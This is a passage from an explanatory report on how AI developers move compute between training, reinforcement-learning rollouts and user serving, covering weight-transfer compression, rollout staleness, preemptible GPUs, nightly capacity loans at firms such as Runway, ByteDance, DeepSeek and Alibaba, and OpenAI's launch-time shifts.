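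Transferring weights can take much longer than the link speed implies. Gao and colleagues connected a training cluster to a serving cluster with 200 Gb/s Ethernet. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model should cross such a link in about 2.5 seconds, but the transfer took 96 seconds, even when each machine sent and fetched only the parts it needed. They then found that more than 95 per cent of the weights did not change from one update to the next. Sending only the changes cut the time to 21 seconds, and on a 1 Gb/s link from 584 seconds to 89. Most of the transfer time overlapped with other work, and the transfers added at most 5 per cent to training time.

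They attribute the unchanged weights to methods that keep the model close to its previous version. Rounding to 16 bits presumably contributes too, since it hides the smallest updates.

The same technique also helps over the public internet. Prime Intellect, which had pre-trained INTELLECT-1 on scattered machines, later used machines around the world for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), sending 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 Gb/s. That paper's own method cut the data sent more than a hundredfold in a live test, without harming training. At the same speed, the 14-minute transfer would take about 8 seconds. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a reduction of about a hundredfold, again without losing information.

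A hundredfold reduction shrinks the terabyte of weights to 10 gigabytes, which even a 10 Gb/s link can carry in 8 seconds. A link like that was close to useless for most of the pre-training layouts considered earlier. The saving applies only to machines that already hold the previous version, so a machine that joins late has to fetch the whole model.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has used this arrangement commercially. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor generated rollouts with its partner Fireworks AI on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model without a direct connection to the training cluster.

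*AuroraRL* (2026) points out that cross-region reinforcement learning depends mainly on how quickly the central trainer can send weights to dispersed workers, whereas systems for cross-region training concentrate on exchanging gradients. Sending these weights takes some engineering even at large companies. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a transfer system that ByteDance uses in production. In a 1,024-GPU job, it cut GPU stall time by up to 6.7 times compared with Nvidia's standard communication library.

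### Learning from old rollouts

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update starts only after every attempt in the batch has finished, and the next batch starts only after the update. This wastes a lot of time. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three-quarters of the attempts finished within 30 per cent of the time the whole batch took. Answers from reasoning models can run to 100,000 tokens or more, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and a single long answer can delay both the update and the next batch.

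In asynchronous training, the rollout machines keep generating while the training cluster updates the weights, so the model learns partly from attempts by older versions of itself. An attempt's staleness is the number of updates between the version that generated it and the version that learns from it.

Long attempts can cause much more staleness than long distances. If an update takes one minute, sending the weights takes 80 seconds and an attempt takes ten minutes, the attempt will be about eleven updates old when it arrives, and the link accounts for little more than one of them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up during generation from the staleness that builds up while finished attempts wait for the trainer. A faster link does not reduce either by much.

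Some systems replace the model's weights in the middle of an attempt, so one attempt can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model that was trained this way, using separate groups of GPUs for rollouts and updates.

#### Correcting for age

Old rollouts are a biased sample of what the current model would do. The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each token by

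ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it.

If the old model gave a token a probability of 10 per cent and the current model gives it 20 per cent, the token counts double, because it is only half as common in the old rollouts as it would be in the current model's.

Multiplying the ratios over a long answer compounds small differences. A difference of 1 per cent per token grows to a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 tokens. Practical methods therefore apply the ratio to each token separately and limit how large or small it can be, which makes training more stable but leaves some bias. *GAC* (2026) traces this approach to IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system that corrected for the delay between the programs that acted and the one that learned.

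Developers can also discard attempts that are too old. But harder problems tend to need longer attempts, so a simple age limit may remove the problems the model could learn most from. To limit this waste, Solar Open 2's developers checked what fraction of an attempt's tokens were fresh, rather than discarding the whole attempt as soon as one token was too old.

#### How old is too old

*DORA* (2026) reports pass rates for a system that allowed rollouts to be up to three updates old. Fresh rollouts passed 58.9 per cent of the time, and those one update old passed 55.6 per cent. The older rollouts were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, which suggests that they came from harder problems. The gap disappeared when problems were grouped by difficulty.

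This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison defined difficulty by pass rate, and comparing pass rates within groups that already have similar pass rates will shrink almost any gap. It also measures how good the old answers were, not how much a newer model learns from them. *DORA* reports a more useful result, that training with this limit converged as well as synchronous training.

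Gao and colleagues allowed rollouts to be one update old and reached nearly the same final scores as their comparison systems, but most of those systems were also one update behind. Wu and colleagues used only fresh weights, and their rewards closely matched those of an ordinary run. They still achieved up to 1.97 times the throughput, so serving hardware can be useful for rollouts even if a developer accepts no staleness.

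Limiting rollouts to an age of one to three updates therefore looks fairly safe. The correction matters more for older rollouts. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies in which longer delays made training less efficient, and proposes a different way to limit the weight given to old rollouts. This method did better than the others tested on Qwen3 models. A single age limit is unlikely to suit all training runs, because ten small updates may change a model less than one large one.

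Using different chips for rollouts and training adds a further mismatch, even when the weights are up to date. The chips may round numbers differently and give the same token slightly different probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. Cursor's engineers adjusted how their software chose experts, which reduced the largest differences between rollouts and training.

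DeepSeek's approach suits serving chips particularly well because V4's rollouts use the same 4-bit expert weights as the version that serves users. During updates, the software rounds a higher-precision copy of those weights to 4 bits, then converts the result to 8 bits without further loss, so rollouts and updates use the same values. A chip that is fast only in low precision can therefore generate V4's rollouts without needing the formats that the backward pass uses.

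### Rollouts on spare and borrowed GPUs

Cloud companies sell spare GPUs at a discount if the customer agrees to give them back at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the discount at 71.5 per cent. It adds that these GPUs tend to be scattered over many machines with slow links between them, so they suit rollouts but not tightly coupled training.

Three systems show what extra rollout machines can add:

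| System | Reserved GPUs | Extra GPUs for rollouts | Throughput compared with reserved GPUs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 8 or 16 H100s | Preemptible H100s, two per machine | 1.51–1.97× |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 H800s | Up to 12 preemptible H800s | 2.17–2.79× |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 or 48 H800s | Up to 16 or 64 H800s that also serve users | 1.31–3.31× |

The largest gains partly reflect a shortage of rollout GPUs in the baselines. Zhu and colleagues' baseline used 4 of its 20 GPUs for rollouts, and Gao and colleagues' larger baseline used 16 of 48. All three teams replayed records of real availability or traffic in their tests. None tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

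Price is a fairer test for the preemptible machines. Wu and colleagues trained on 28 to 49 per cent more tokens per dollar than with reserved GPUs alone. Zhu and colleagues also compared their system with a fixed pool of slightly more rollout GPUs than it had on average. The fixed pool was no faster, so interruptions caused little slowdown.

That depends on saving unfinished rollouts. Wu and colleagues interrupted half of their extra machines 200 seconds into a step. Moving the unfinished rollouts to other machines caused 76 per cent less delay than restarting them. Restarting can also distort what the model learns. If an operator takes the machines back every two hours, a rollout that needs three hours will never finish, and the model will learn only from shorter ones. DeepSeek runs V4's rollouts on a shared cluster where the scheduler may stop any job at any time, so its software saves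 each token as the model produces it.

Other developers do similar things. According to Zhu and colleagues, ByteDance's Seed team uses discounted GPUs for rollouts, and Kimi and Prime Intellect use idle machines.

#### Sharing a GPU with users

Gao and colleagues went further and ran rollouts on GPUs that were serving users at the same time. Each GPU held two models, one for the users and one for the rollouts. The software let the rollouts proceed only when it estimated that every waiting user would still get a response in time. It also kept about a fifth of the memory free for users. If a burst of traffic began to fill that space, the software halved the memory for rollouts, stopped the affected rollouts and sent them to other GPUs.

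They tested this on a serving cluster with a day of recorded Microsoft traffic. The table gives the delay that only the slowest 1 per cent of requests exceeded. The figures without rollouts come from a different serving system, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model that users were using | Delay | Without rollouts | With rollouts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | First token | 315 ms | 338 ms | 500 ms |
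| 7 billion parameters | Each later token | 118 ms | 136 ms | 150 ms |
| 32 billion parameters | First token | 716 ms | 838 ms | 1,000 ms |
| 32 billion parameters | Each later token | 313 ms | 398 ms | 450 ms |

Rollouts made the slowest responses 7 to 27 per cent slower, but delays stayed within every limit. The limits were generous. A delay of 450 milliseconds per token is just over two tokens per second, which few paying customers would tolerate for long. A company that sells fast answers would have less spare capacity for rollouts.

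Switching whole GPUs back and forth worked much worse. The slowest 1 per cent of users waited at least 1.2 seconds for the first token with the smaller model and 2.4 seconds with the larger. Loading a model takes tens of seconds, while traffic can jump within one second. In the Microsoft recording, the busiest second of one five-minute period had more than four times the average traffic.

The amount of spare capacity is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues report that serving GPUs used only 18.9 per cent of their compute and 14.3 per cent of their memory on average. They measured this by replaying recorded traffic on eight H800s with an 8-billion-parameter model, not on a live fleet, so the figures depend on how many GPUs they chose to use. A company with more demand than it can serve, as Microsoft says it has, may have much less to spare.

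Sharing a GPU between two models gets harder when the models are large, because the second model takes memory that the users' key-value caches need. *ModelLess* (2026) therefore hands over whole GPUs, and reactivating the serving model then takes a few seconds.

Capacity can also move the other way. Zhu and colleagues used idle training GPUs for rollouts between updates. The switch took about 6 seconds, and switching back took 3 to 4, because the software kept both programs ready. When only four GPUs were available for rollouts, borrowing the training GPUs roughly doubled throughput. Adding a machine from outside took 56 to 67 seconds of preparation and another 11 to 18 seconds to bring in the new weights.

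Chip designers have also noticed that serving and rollouts are similar. Gupta and Mugazambi describe Google's TPU 8i as optimised for post-training and list its main workload as "sampling, serving, and reasoning". Sampling here means generating text from the model, as in a rollout. This supports using the 8i for the inference part of the reinforcement learning cycle.

### Waiting for tools

A coding agent may spend minutes waiting for a program to compile or tests to finish, and that work runs on ordinary processors. If that work is the bottleneck, borrowing more accelerators won't help.

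A slow tool delays one attempt, but the accelerator can work on others in the meantime. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model on one TPU 8t, the chip holds 100 conversations in memory, reads 210 gigabytes per step and produces about 3,100 tokens per second. If half of the conversations are waiting for tools, the chip advances only 50 at a time, but each step is quicker because it has fewer caches to read. Throughput falls to about 2,500 tokens per second, a loss of only a fifth. If 90 are waiting, throughput falls to about 1,000, a loss of two-thirds. Tools that take up most of an attempt's time therefore greatly reduce throughput, unless the operator moves the waiting caches elsewhere to make room for more attempts.

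The published measurements don't show how common this is. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of their software-engineering rollouts to reading the weights rather than to tools. But they base their estimate of 216 seconds with unlimited GPUs on the average length of an attempt, which presumably includes tool time, and they don't report that time separately. In Gao and colleagues' simpler tasks, the next turn usually came within ten seconds.

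A single cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, and its engineers worked on fitting more of them onto each machine. When the scheduler stops a GPU job, the platform keeps the sandboxes and their results so that the job can resume without repeating commands. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of sandboxes across several clusters that can grow independently of the GPUs for training and inference. Gao and colleagues also put their sandboxes on a separate cluster without GPUs.

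The faster processors beside Google's new TPUs are less relevant here. Gupta and Mugazambi say these processors prevent delays in preparing data for the TPUs, whereas tools can run on other machines.

A developer that borrows serving chips must therefore also find sandboxes for them. Gao and colleagues ran about 16 attempts per GPU. At that rate, 10,000 borrowed GPUs would need about 160,000 sandboxes. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, which are probably easier to find than accelerators, especially for a large cloud company, but they still have to be ready when the accelerators become free. For agent tasks with slow tools, a sudden expansion could easily run out of sandboxes before it runs out of chips.

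### How large reinforcement learning is beside pre-training

xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, released in July 2025, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). This is the best-known figure for a frontier model. No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure in 2026, so it is unclear whether an equal split is now typical.

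Even the Grok 4 figure is rough. Ord puts the post-training at approximately 10²⁶ operations, while half of Epoch's estimate for the whole model would be more than twice that. He notes that the model's performance doesn't seem to have improved much despite all this compute, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at this scale, so other developers might reasonably have spent less.

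An equal split would still leave a lot of work for serving hardware. If "equal" refers to chip time, and generation takes 73 per cent of reinforcement learning as in the illustration, rollouts account for 36 per cent of the chip time for the whole model. If it refers to operations, and pre-training also runs at 40 per cent utilisation, rollouts would take 53 per cent of the chip time, because generation is so inefficient. Chips without a training network could therefore supply roughly a third to a half of the chip time, provided the developer has enough sandboxes and a large enough cluster for the updates.

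Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, though the machines may do exactly the same thing in both cases. At deployment, a developer uses more compute on a user's request to get a better answer. During training, the developer uses the extra compute to produce better results and then trains a model on them, so part of the improvement remains in the weights.

Ord uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, to show how far inference during training can go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of possible positions for each move. It then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and used the improved network in the next round. After 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds, it was far stronger than any human player. Ord is unsure whether the same process would work for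 language models, since the gains might stop early or each round might take too long.

He expects inference at deployment to reduce the need for very large data centres, because a developer can spread it over many locations. Judging by the systems described here, much of the inference during training can probably be spread out too. Rollouts need regular weight updates, but a developer using a finished model to write training data for the next one doesn't need them. Serving machines can do that work almost without modification, and the developer can collect the results days later.

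## Daily loans between serving and research

Serving machines can generate rollouts or training data only when user traffic leaves spare capacity, and much of that capacity comes at regular hours. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes the daily cycle at Runway, which makes video-generation models. Runway has users around the world, but its traffic follows North American working hours. It peaks at about 9 a.m. New York time and is lowest at about 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak.

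A company that keeps enough serving machines for the busiest hour has many idle ones at other times. In a capacity loan, the company lends these idle machines to researchers for a few hours, with the right to take them back for serving.

### How a loan works

The steps are similar in most systems. Runway's version shows them clearly.

1. **Forecast.** The software reads the past seven days of request counts, minute by minute, and works out how many GPUs each model needs at different times. Runway divides the week into five kinds of period, such as weekday nights and the weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m.
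2. **Drain.** The serving software shrinks as demand falls, and the surplus machines stop taking requests.
3. **Hand over.** The surplus machines join the research cluster, with a label that marks them as temporary.
4. **Run preemptible jobs.** The research scheduler fills the temporary machines with jobs that it may stop at short notice. Each research team also has a reserved share on machines that never leave.
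5. **Reclaim.** Before the morning peak, the scheduler stops the jobs on the temporary machines, puts them back in the queue, and returns the machines to serving.

Runway's engineers can review each new schedule before it takes effect. Dorsey and Kafonek write that a few fixed periods have captured most of the available savings and can fail in far fewer ways than continuous automatic adjustment.

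### Why some idle machines have to stay

A lender cannot give away every machine that happens to be idle, because requests arrive unevenly. Let ρ be the share of time that serving machines are busy with requests. (This is not the arithmetic utilisation discussed earlier, which can be very low even on a busy chip.) In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

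service time / (1 − ρ).

When a machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, a request takes ten times as long as it would on an idle machine. Halving the spare capacity doubles that time, so at 95 per cent a request takes twenty times as long. At 98 per cent it takes fifty times as long.

Dorsey and Kafonek use these multiples to explain why Runway keeps spare machines. Waits are much shorter in a large pool, because whichever machine becomes free first can take the next request. With 100 machines at 95 per cent, the average wait is no more than a fifth of the service time by the standard formula. But a burst can still cause delays that outlast it. In their example, 100 GPUs each complete one request per second and 95 requests arrive per second. If arrivals rise to 110 per second for two minutes, they create a backlog of 1,200 requests. When arrivals return to 95 per second, the GPUs can reduce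 the backlog by only five requests per second, so clearing it takes another four minutes.

Larger pools need proportionally less headroom. If an average of R machines are busy, random variation is around √R machines, so a common rule is to keep

R + β√R

machines, where β is a small safety factor. For the same limit on slow responses, Runway's engineers estimate that a pool of four GPUs can safely be about 70 per cent busy and a pool of 400 over 95 per cent. By this rule, a fleet with 10,000 busy machines would need only a few hundred more to absorb random variation.

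Large fleets still need headroom because machines fail, forecasts can be wrong and loaned machines take time to return. Suppose demand climbs steadily from half its peak to the full peak over six hours, or by about 8 per cent of the peak every hour. If loaned machines take an hour to come back, the operator has to recall them an hour before they are needed and keep a reserve in case the forecast is too low.

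### ByteDance's capacity loans

*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced capacity loans in a scheduler designed at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and later published under the name Lyra. ByteDance's serving cluster had about 4,000 GPUs, and during one week in October 2020, demand in its busiest hours was about 2.2 times that in its quietest. On average, about 35 per cent of the GPUs had no serving job, while researchers' jobs waited in a queue for the training cluster.

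ByteDance mostly trained on Nvidia V100s and served on T4s, which were weaker and had half as much memory. Three loaned servers could do about as much work as one training server. Training jobs could easily move to the loaned servers only if their owners had not asked for a particular GPU, which was true of at most 21 per cent of jobs.

Aryl combined loans with elastic training, in which a job can gain or lose machines while it runs. Each extra worker processes another slice of the training data, which makes the total batch larger. A much larger batch can make the model learn less well unless the developer adjusts other settings. Aryl therefore changed the number of workers only within a set range, and only for models that had scaled well in tests. Elastic jobs made up about 5 per cent of all jobs but used 36 per cent of the training cluster's resources.

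Elastic jobs make it easier to return machines. When the serving cluster recalls some servers, Aryl first removes the extra workers from elastic jobs, which slows those jobs without stopping them. In the main simulation, this freed an average of 53 per cent of the servers each recall required.

For the rest, Aryl has to choose which jobs to stop. It scores each server by adding up, for every job on it, one divided by the number of servers that job uses. A server running one job that spans two servers scores 0.5, and a server running two such jobs scores 1. Aryl picks the server with the lowest score and stops its jobs on every server they use, which may empty other servers too. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process until it has enough servers.

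Li and colleagues simulated the system on 15 days of records from 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 serving GPUs, with 50,390 training jobs.

| | Average wait in the queue | Average time from submission to completion | GPUs in use across both clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loans or elastic jobs | 51 min | 4.6 h | 52% |
| Loans only | 37 min | 3.4 h | 66% |
| Loans and elastic jobs | 33 min | 3.1 h | 66% |

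In simulation, using both methods cut the average wait by a factor of 1.53 and the average completion time by a factor of 1.50. On a real test system with 64 GPUs, the improvements were smaller, with factors of 1.38 and 1.22. The simulation assumed that an elastic job's speed rises in exact proportion to its number of workers, which is somewhat optimistic.

The gains also went mainly to a minority of jobs, because even without loans the median job waited less than a minute, while 5 per cent waited more than two hours. Loans are a good way to shorten a long queue of ordinary jobs, but Aryl's results are very weak evidence about frontier training runs, since its elastic jobs trained models such as ResNet and BERT, which are tiny by current standards.

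### DeepSeek's nights in GPU-hours

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview of its serving system from early 2025, gives one of the few public figures on such loans for a large language model. DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models on H800s, the same kind of GPU it had used to train V3, and mostly in the number formats used for training. During the day it ran the models on all available nodes (servers with eight GPUs each). At night it used fewer nodes and gave the others to research and training.

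Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February, serving used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. The peak was 2,224 GPUs, slightly more than the 2,048 in the V3 training run. The average gap below the peak was 51.25 nodes, so the spare capacity was

51.25 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 9,840 GPU-hours a day.

This equals 410 GPUs running around the clock. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its accounts, it was worth about $20,000 a day.

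At that rate, the spare serving capacity would take about 285 days to supply the 2.8 million GPU-hours that the V3 training run used in 57 days. Even this assumes that every spare hour went into useful training, with none lost to starting, stopping or moving jobs. DeepSeek did not report how it divided the night-time capacity between training and other research.

The figures cover a single day, and DeepSeek's service was growing quickly at the time, so other days may have looked quite different. On that day, the average was 82 per cent of the peak, well above the ratio in ByteDance's older cluster. DeepSeek could therefore lend less than a fifth of its peak serving capacity, averaged over the day.

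DeepSeek also offered lower prices at night. A discount moves some users' work into the quiet hours, which leaves fewer machines for researchers but brings in money. A company can therefore keep its machines busy at night without lending them to researchers. Customers with large batches of documents to process are an obvious market for the discount.

Spare capacity at DeepSeek probably came in convenient blocks. Each decode group had 18 nodes, or 144 GPUs, and each prefill group had four nodes. Closing one decode group would free GPUs that already exchange data quickly enough for expert parallelism. Those GPUs would be enough for many experiments and for fine-tuning fairly large models.

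### How long a handover takes

Runway's loans are slow because its cloud provider needs 20 to 60 minutes to take each machine out of one cluster and set it up in another. The moves there and back take up 8 to 25 per cent of an eight-hour loan.

A single shared cluster would avoid this, since the scheduler could assign the GPU to a different job. Dorsey and Kafonek give two reasons for keeping serving and research apart. In a shared cluster, a faulty research job or an overly broad access permission could interrupt service to customers. Separate clusters also let researchers run newer drivers and networking software before Runway considers them reliable enough for customers, and some of those updates have caused failures.

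They write that the system involves "no tradeoff", because Runway now serves users with fewer GPUs and shorter waits. But they do not publish the number of GPUs lent or the change in waiting times, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from loans and how much from better allocation among Runway's own models.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, shares one cluster among many kinds of work. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) studies six months of its records, covering 155,410 GPUs and 81 departments. A department can mark a serving job as "Standby" for a chosen period and receive a rebate. The system then stops the job's main program but keeps its container, the package of software around the program, ready on the machine. Meanwhile, preemptible jobs can use the GPUs at a discount.

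When the serving job returns, the preemptible job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and exit. Jobs take 13 seconds on average, and the system kills fewer than 5 per cent of them for exceeding the limit. After that, the serving program still has to start again, and a large model can take minutes to load. Standby capacity rose to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and preemptible jobs used about 90 per cent of it on average.

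*ModelLess*, a November 2026 paper from Ant Group, addresses that last delay. Its system keeps the idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory instead of deleting them. For GLM-5.2, a large language model spread over eight GPUs, releasing the GPUs takes about one second and restoring the model takes three to four seconds, compared with over four minutes to start it from nothing.

Such short handovers also make it possible to lend GPUs between bursts of requests, at any time of day. Many of Ant's models have few users, and their GPUs sit idle during these gaps. The researchers replayed a week of requests to such models on 1,100 H20s. If the system lent a model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and could restore the model in five seconds, about 38 per cent of GPU time was available for loans. If restoring the model took four minutes, the share fell to less than 8 per cent.

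The 38 per cent is an upper bound because it assumes that borrowers always have work ready and that all of a model's machines become idle together. It also depends on a loose service target, which mainly limited how many requests could wait more than 90 seconds. If no more than 1 per cent of a model's requests could be delayed at all by restoration, only about 15 per cent of GPU time was available. The researchers also deliberately chose models with little traffic, so a developer with a few very popular models should expect much less.

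Half of these loans lasted about a minute or less, and owners recalled each GPU 99 times a day on average. But 59 per cent of the idle time came in stretches of more than an hour, so a borrower that can tolerate many interruptions still gets long periods of work.

The system lends the capacity to batch requests and rollouts. Batch requests can wait for hours, so when interrupted they go back into a queue or pause with their key-value caches in ordinary memory. On one eight-GPU machine, pausing produced 22 per cent more tokens than stopping and restarting. Rollouts cannot pause because the training cluster is waiting for them, so the system moves unfinished ones to other machines and recomputes their caches. The researchers have not yet tested the rollout part from end to end.

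Even the batch loans delayed responses for some users. In the same test, the slowest 1 per cent waited at least 10 to 11 seconds for their first token. The batch job's exit added to the time needed to restore the model.

### Idle GPUs that few jobs can use

A scheduler may have thousands of free GPUs and still be unable to start a job on 128 of them. This is called fragmentation, and Li and colleagues found several causes at Alibaba. Small jobs often leave part of an eight-GPU server free, which a job that needs whole servers can't use. Sometimes the GPUs are free but other jobs have taken the server's CPUs. For jobs that need eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores on one server, these two problems made 28 per cent of idle GPUs unavailable.

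The network causes a further problem. Each of Alibaba's lowest-level switches connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and traffic between switches has less bandwidth. In a benchmark, all-reduce bandwidth was 27 per cent higher when all the GPUs were under one switch. Users therefore often ask for that arrangement. The researchers counted how many large jobs the cluster's free capacity could accommodate with and without this condition:

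| GPU | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nvidia L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A, from another maker | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Mixed GPUs | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

The cluster had enough free A100s for eight 128-GPU jobs, but no single switch had 128 free. Requiring all of a job's GPUs to be under one switch may often delay the job by more time than it saves. Suppose a job spends a fifth of its time waiting for all-reduces when it runs under one switch. With the slower connection between switches, it would take only about 5 per cent longer. Many users would probably accept that to start tonight instead of next week, although congestion on a busy network could make the slowdown worse.

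Chip types divide the pool further. Over 99 per cent of jobs at Alibaba specified a GPU model, compared with 6 per cent in an earlier study of a GPU cluster. The fleet includes at least a dozen models from several makers, and they differ enough to give users good reason to choose. XPU-A, for example, had better specifications than Nvidia's H20, but at first it ran generative models at only 80 per cent of the H20's speed. After engineers rewrote key routines, departments requested 2.5 times as many XPU-As for high-priority work.

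Alibaba's software also moves running jobs onto fewer servers to free up whole ones. In a replay of two months of records, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2 per cent. The software can't move the 40 per cent of tasks that users have locked in place as critical to their business.

Jobs with guaranteed capacity occupied 68 per cent of Alibaba's GPUs, and preemptible jobs raised the total to 93 per cent. Only some of the extra 25 percentage points came from Standby loans; the rest came from GPUs that nobody had reserved. Allocation is also a poor measure of use, since online serving jobs used a median of only 6 per cent of their GPUs' processing units.

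### Jobs that suit borrowed machines

At Alibaba, the borrowers were mostly running inference. Low-priority, preemptible capacity handled 98.6 per cent of offline inference, such as evaluating models and generating data, but only 5.9 per cent of training. Users paid more for guaranteed machines because training jobs need long, stable periods to make progress.

The cost of an interruption depends on how much work a job loses. Alibaba's scheduler estimates it as

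GPUs in the job × time since the job last saved its state.

Stopping a 64-GPU job half an hour after its last save would lose 32 GPU-hours of work, while stopping a 512-GPU job only five minutes after its last save would lose about 43. The scheduler stops the jobs that would lose the least work, and this, together with smarter placement, cut the average completion time of preemptible jobs by 24 per cent. A loan with a fixed end time is easier to handle because the job can save its state just before the loan ends.

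Rollouts, data generation, evaluations, small experiments and some fine-tuning can therefore run well on loaned machines. Each job needs only a few machines, and most can continue with fewer or restart with little loss. In ByteDance's tests, stopping a training job, moving it and reloading its saved state took an average of 63 seconds. But many ByteDance users did not save checkpoints, so their jobs had to start over.

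Large synchronous runs are much harder to expand with borrowed machines, because every machine has to wait whenever others join or leave. Suppose a run has 10,000 permanent GPUs and borrows more for eight hours each night. It stops once in the evening to add the borrowed machines and once in the morning to remove them. The table shows the change in total work per day, assuming the borrowed GPUs are otherwise as useful as the permanent ones.

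| GPUs borrowed for 8 hours | No stops | Two 5-minute stops | Two 30-minute stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +3.3% | +2.6% | −1.0% |
| 5,000 | +16.7% | +15.8% | +11.5% |

If each stop lasts half an hour, borrowing speeds up the run only if the loan exceeds about 1,330 GPUs. A loan of 5,000 still looks worthwhile, but it speeds up the run by at most a sixth, even though it makes the cluster 50 per cent larger at night.

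The real gain would be smaller, because with 50 per cent more machines the developer has to either use larger batches, which can make training less efficient, or give each GPU less work between all-reduces. The borrowed GPUs also need a network suited to training. A recall at short notice is a bigger problem. If the developer has spread the optimiser's running averages across all the copies of the model to save memory, some of those averages leave with the borrowed machines. Saving the full state of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes two minutes at 100 gigabytes per second, but Alibaba's preemptible jobs have to leave within one minute.

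Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets machines join and leave freely, avoids most of these problems, but Google has tested it on a day-night cycle only with a small model. Alibaba's records can't show how well large runs would work on such a cycle, because they exclude the pre-training of its largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware. The largest generative-AI job in the shared cluster still used over 2,000 GPUs at once and more than 800,000 GPU-hours in total.

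A loan can also help a large training run indirectly. If DeepSeek moved 9,840 GPU-hours of small jobs a day from its training cluster to idle serving machines, it would free the equivalent of 410 GPUs in the training cluster, which the main run could use day and night. This works only if the small jobs can wait until the evening. At Alibaba, training jobs requested many more GPUs by day than late at night, so the researchers' busiest hours overlapped with the users'.

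## Capacity shifts around launches and shortages

Daily loans follow a forecast, so researchers know roughly when they will lose the machines. Product launches and shortages come with much less warning. The best-documented cases are from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in most of them capacity moved towards serving users.

### OpenAI's image launch, March 2025

In late March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and many people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Willison, 2025), which summarises an interview with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, one spike brought a million new users in an hour, and 100 million people signed up in the first week.

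OpenAI's quickest response was to limit use. By 28 March, chief executive Sam Altman had posted that "our GPUs are melting" and that OpenAI would temporarily restrict image generation while making it more efficient (Fortune, 2025). Free users would soon get three images a day.

OpenAI also took machines from its researchers and slowed the release of other features, Altman told Bloomberg in May, according to Okemwa's *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*. He said the company did not have hundreds of thousands of GPUs sitting idle. In a company video that The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025) dates to 17 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise said the company had decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment". He called this "sacrificing the future for the present".

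Neither Altman nor Brockman said how many GPUs moved, how long the move took or when the researchers got them back. Both also had a reason to stress the shortage. Altman was talking about Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes Brockman's video partly as a defence of the company's spending and partly as an excuse for falling behind. But the basic claim is probably true, because the two executives told the same unflattering story seven months apart.

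Moving machines from research to serving was the easy direction technically, since a research cluster usually has more than enough network capacity for serving. Shared software probably helped too. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that ChatGPT's image generation uses the GPT architecture and shares its core software with the text models. Operators therefore had much less new software to set up on the borrowed machines than they would have had with an unrelated image model.

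Extra GPUs don't solve every launch problem. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled that the login system was a major bottleneck in ChatGPT's first weeks in late 2022. Borrowed accelerators would not have fixed it. The routines that ran the model for users were also fairly inefficient, so engineers replaced them with faster ones that OpenAI's researchers already had. This had much the same effect as adding machines.

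### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Traffic on its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, doubled within 48 hours, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman promised on 8 August to double GPT-5 limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers once the rollout was complete, but said it was taking longer than expected.

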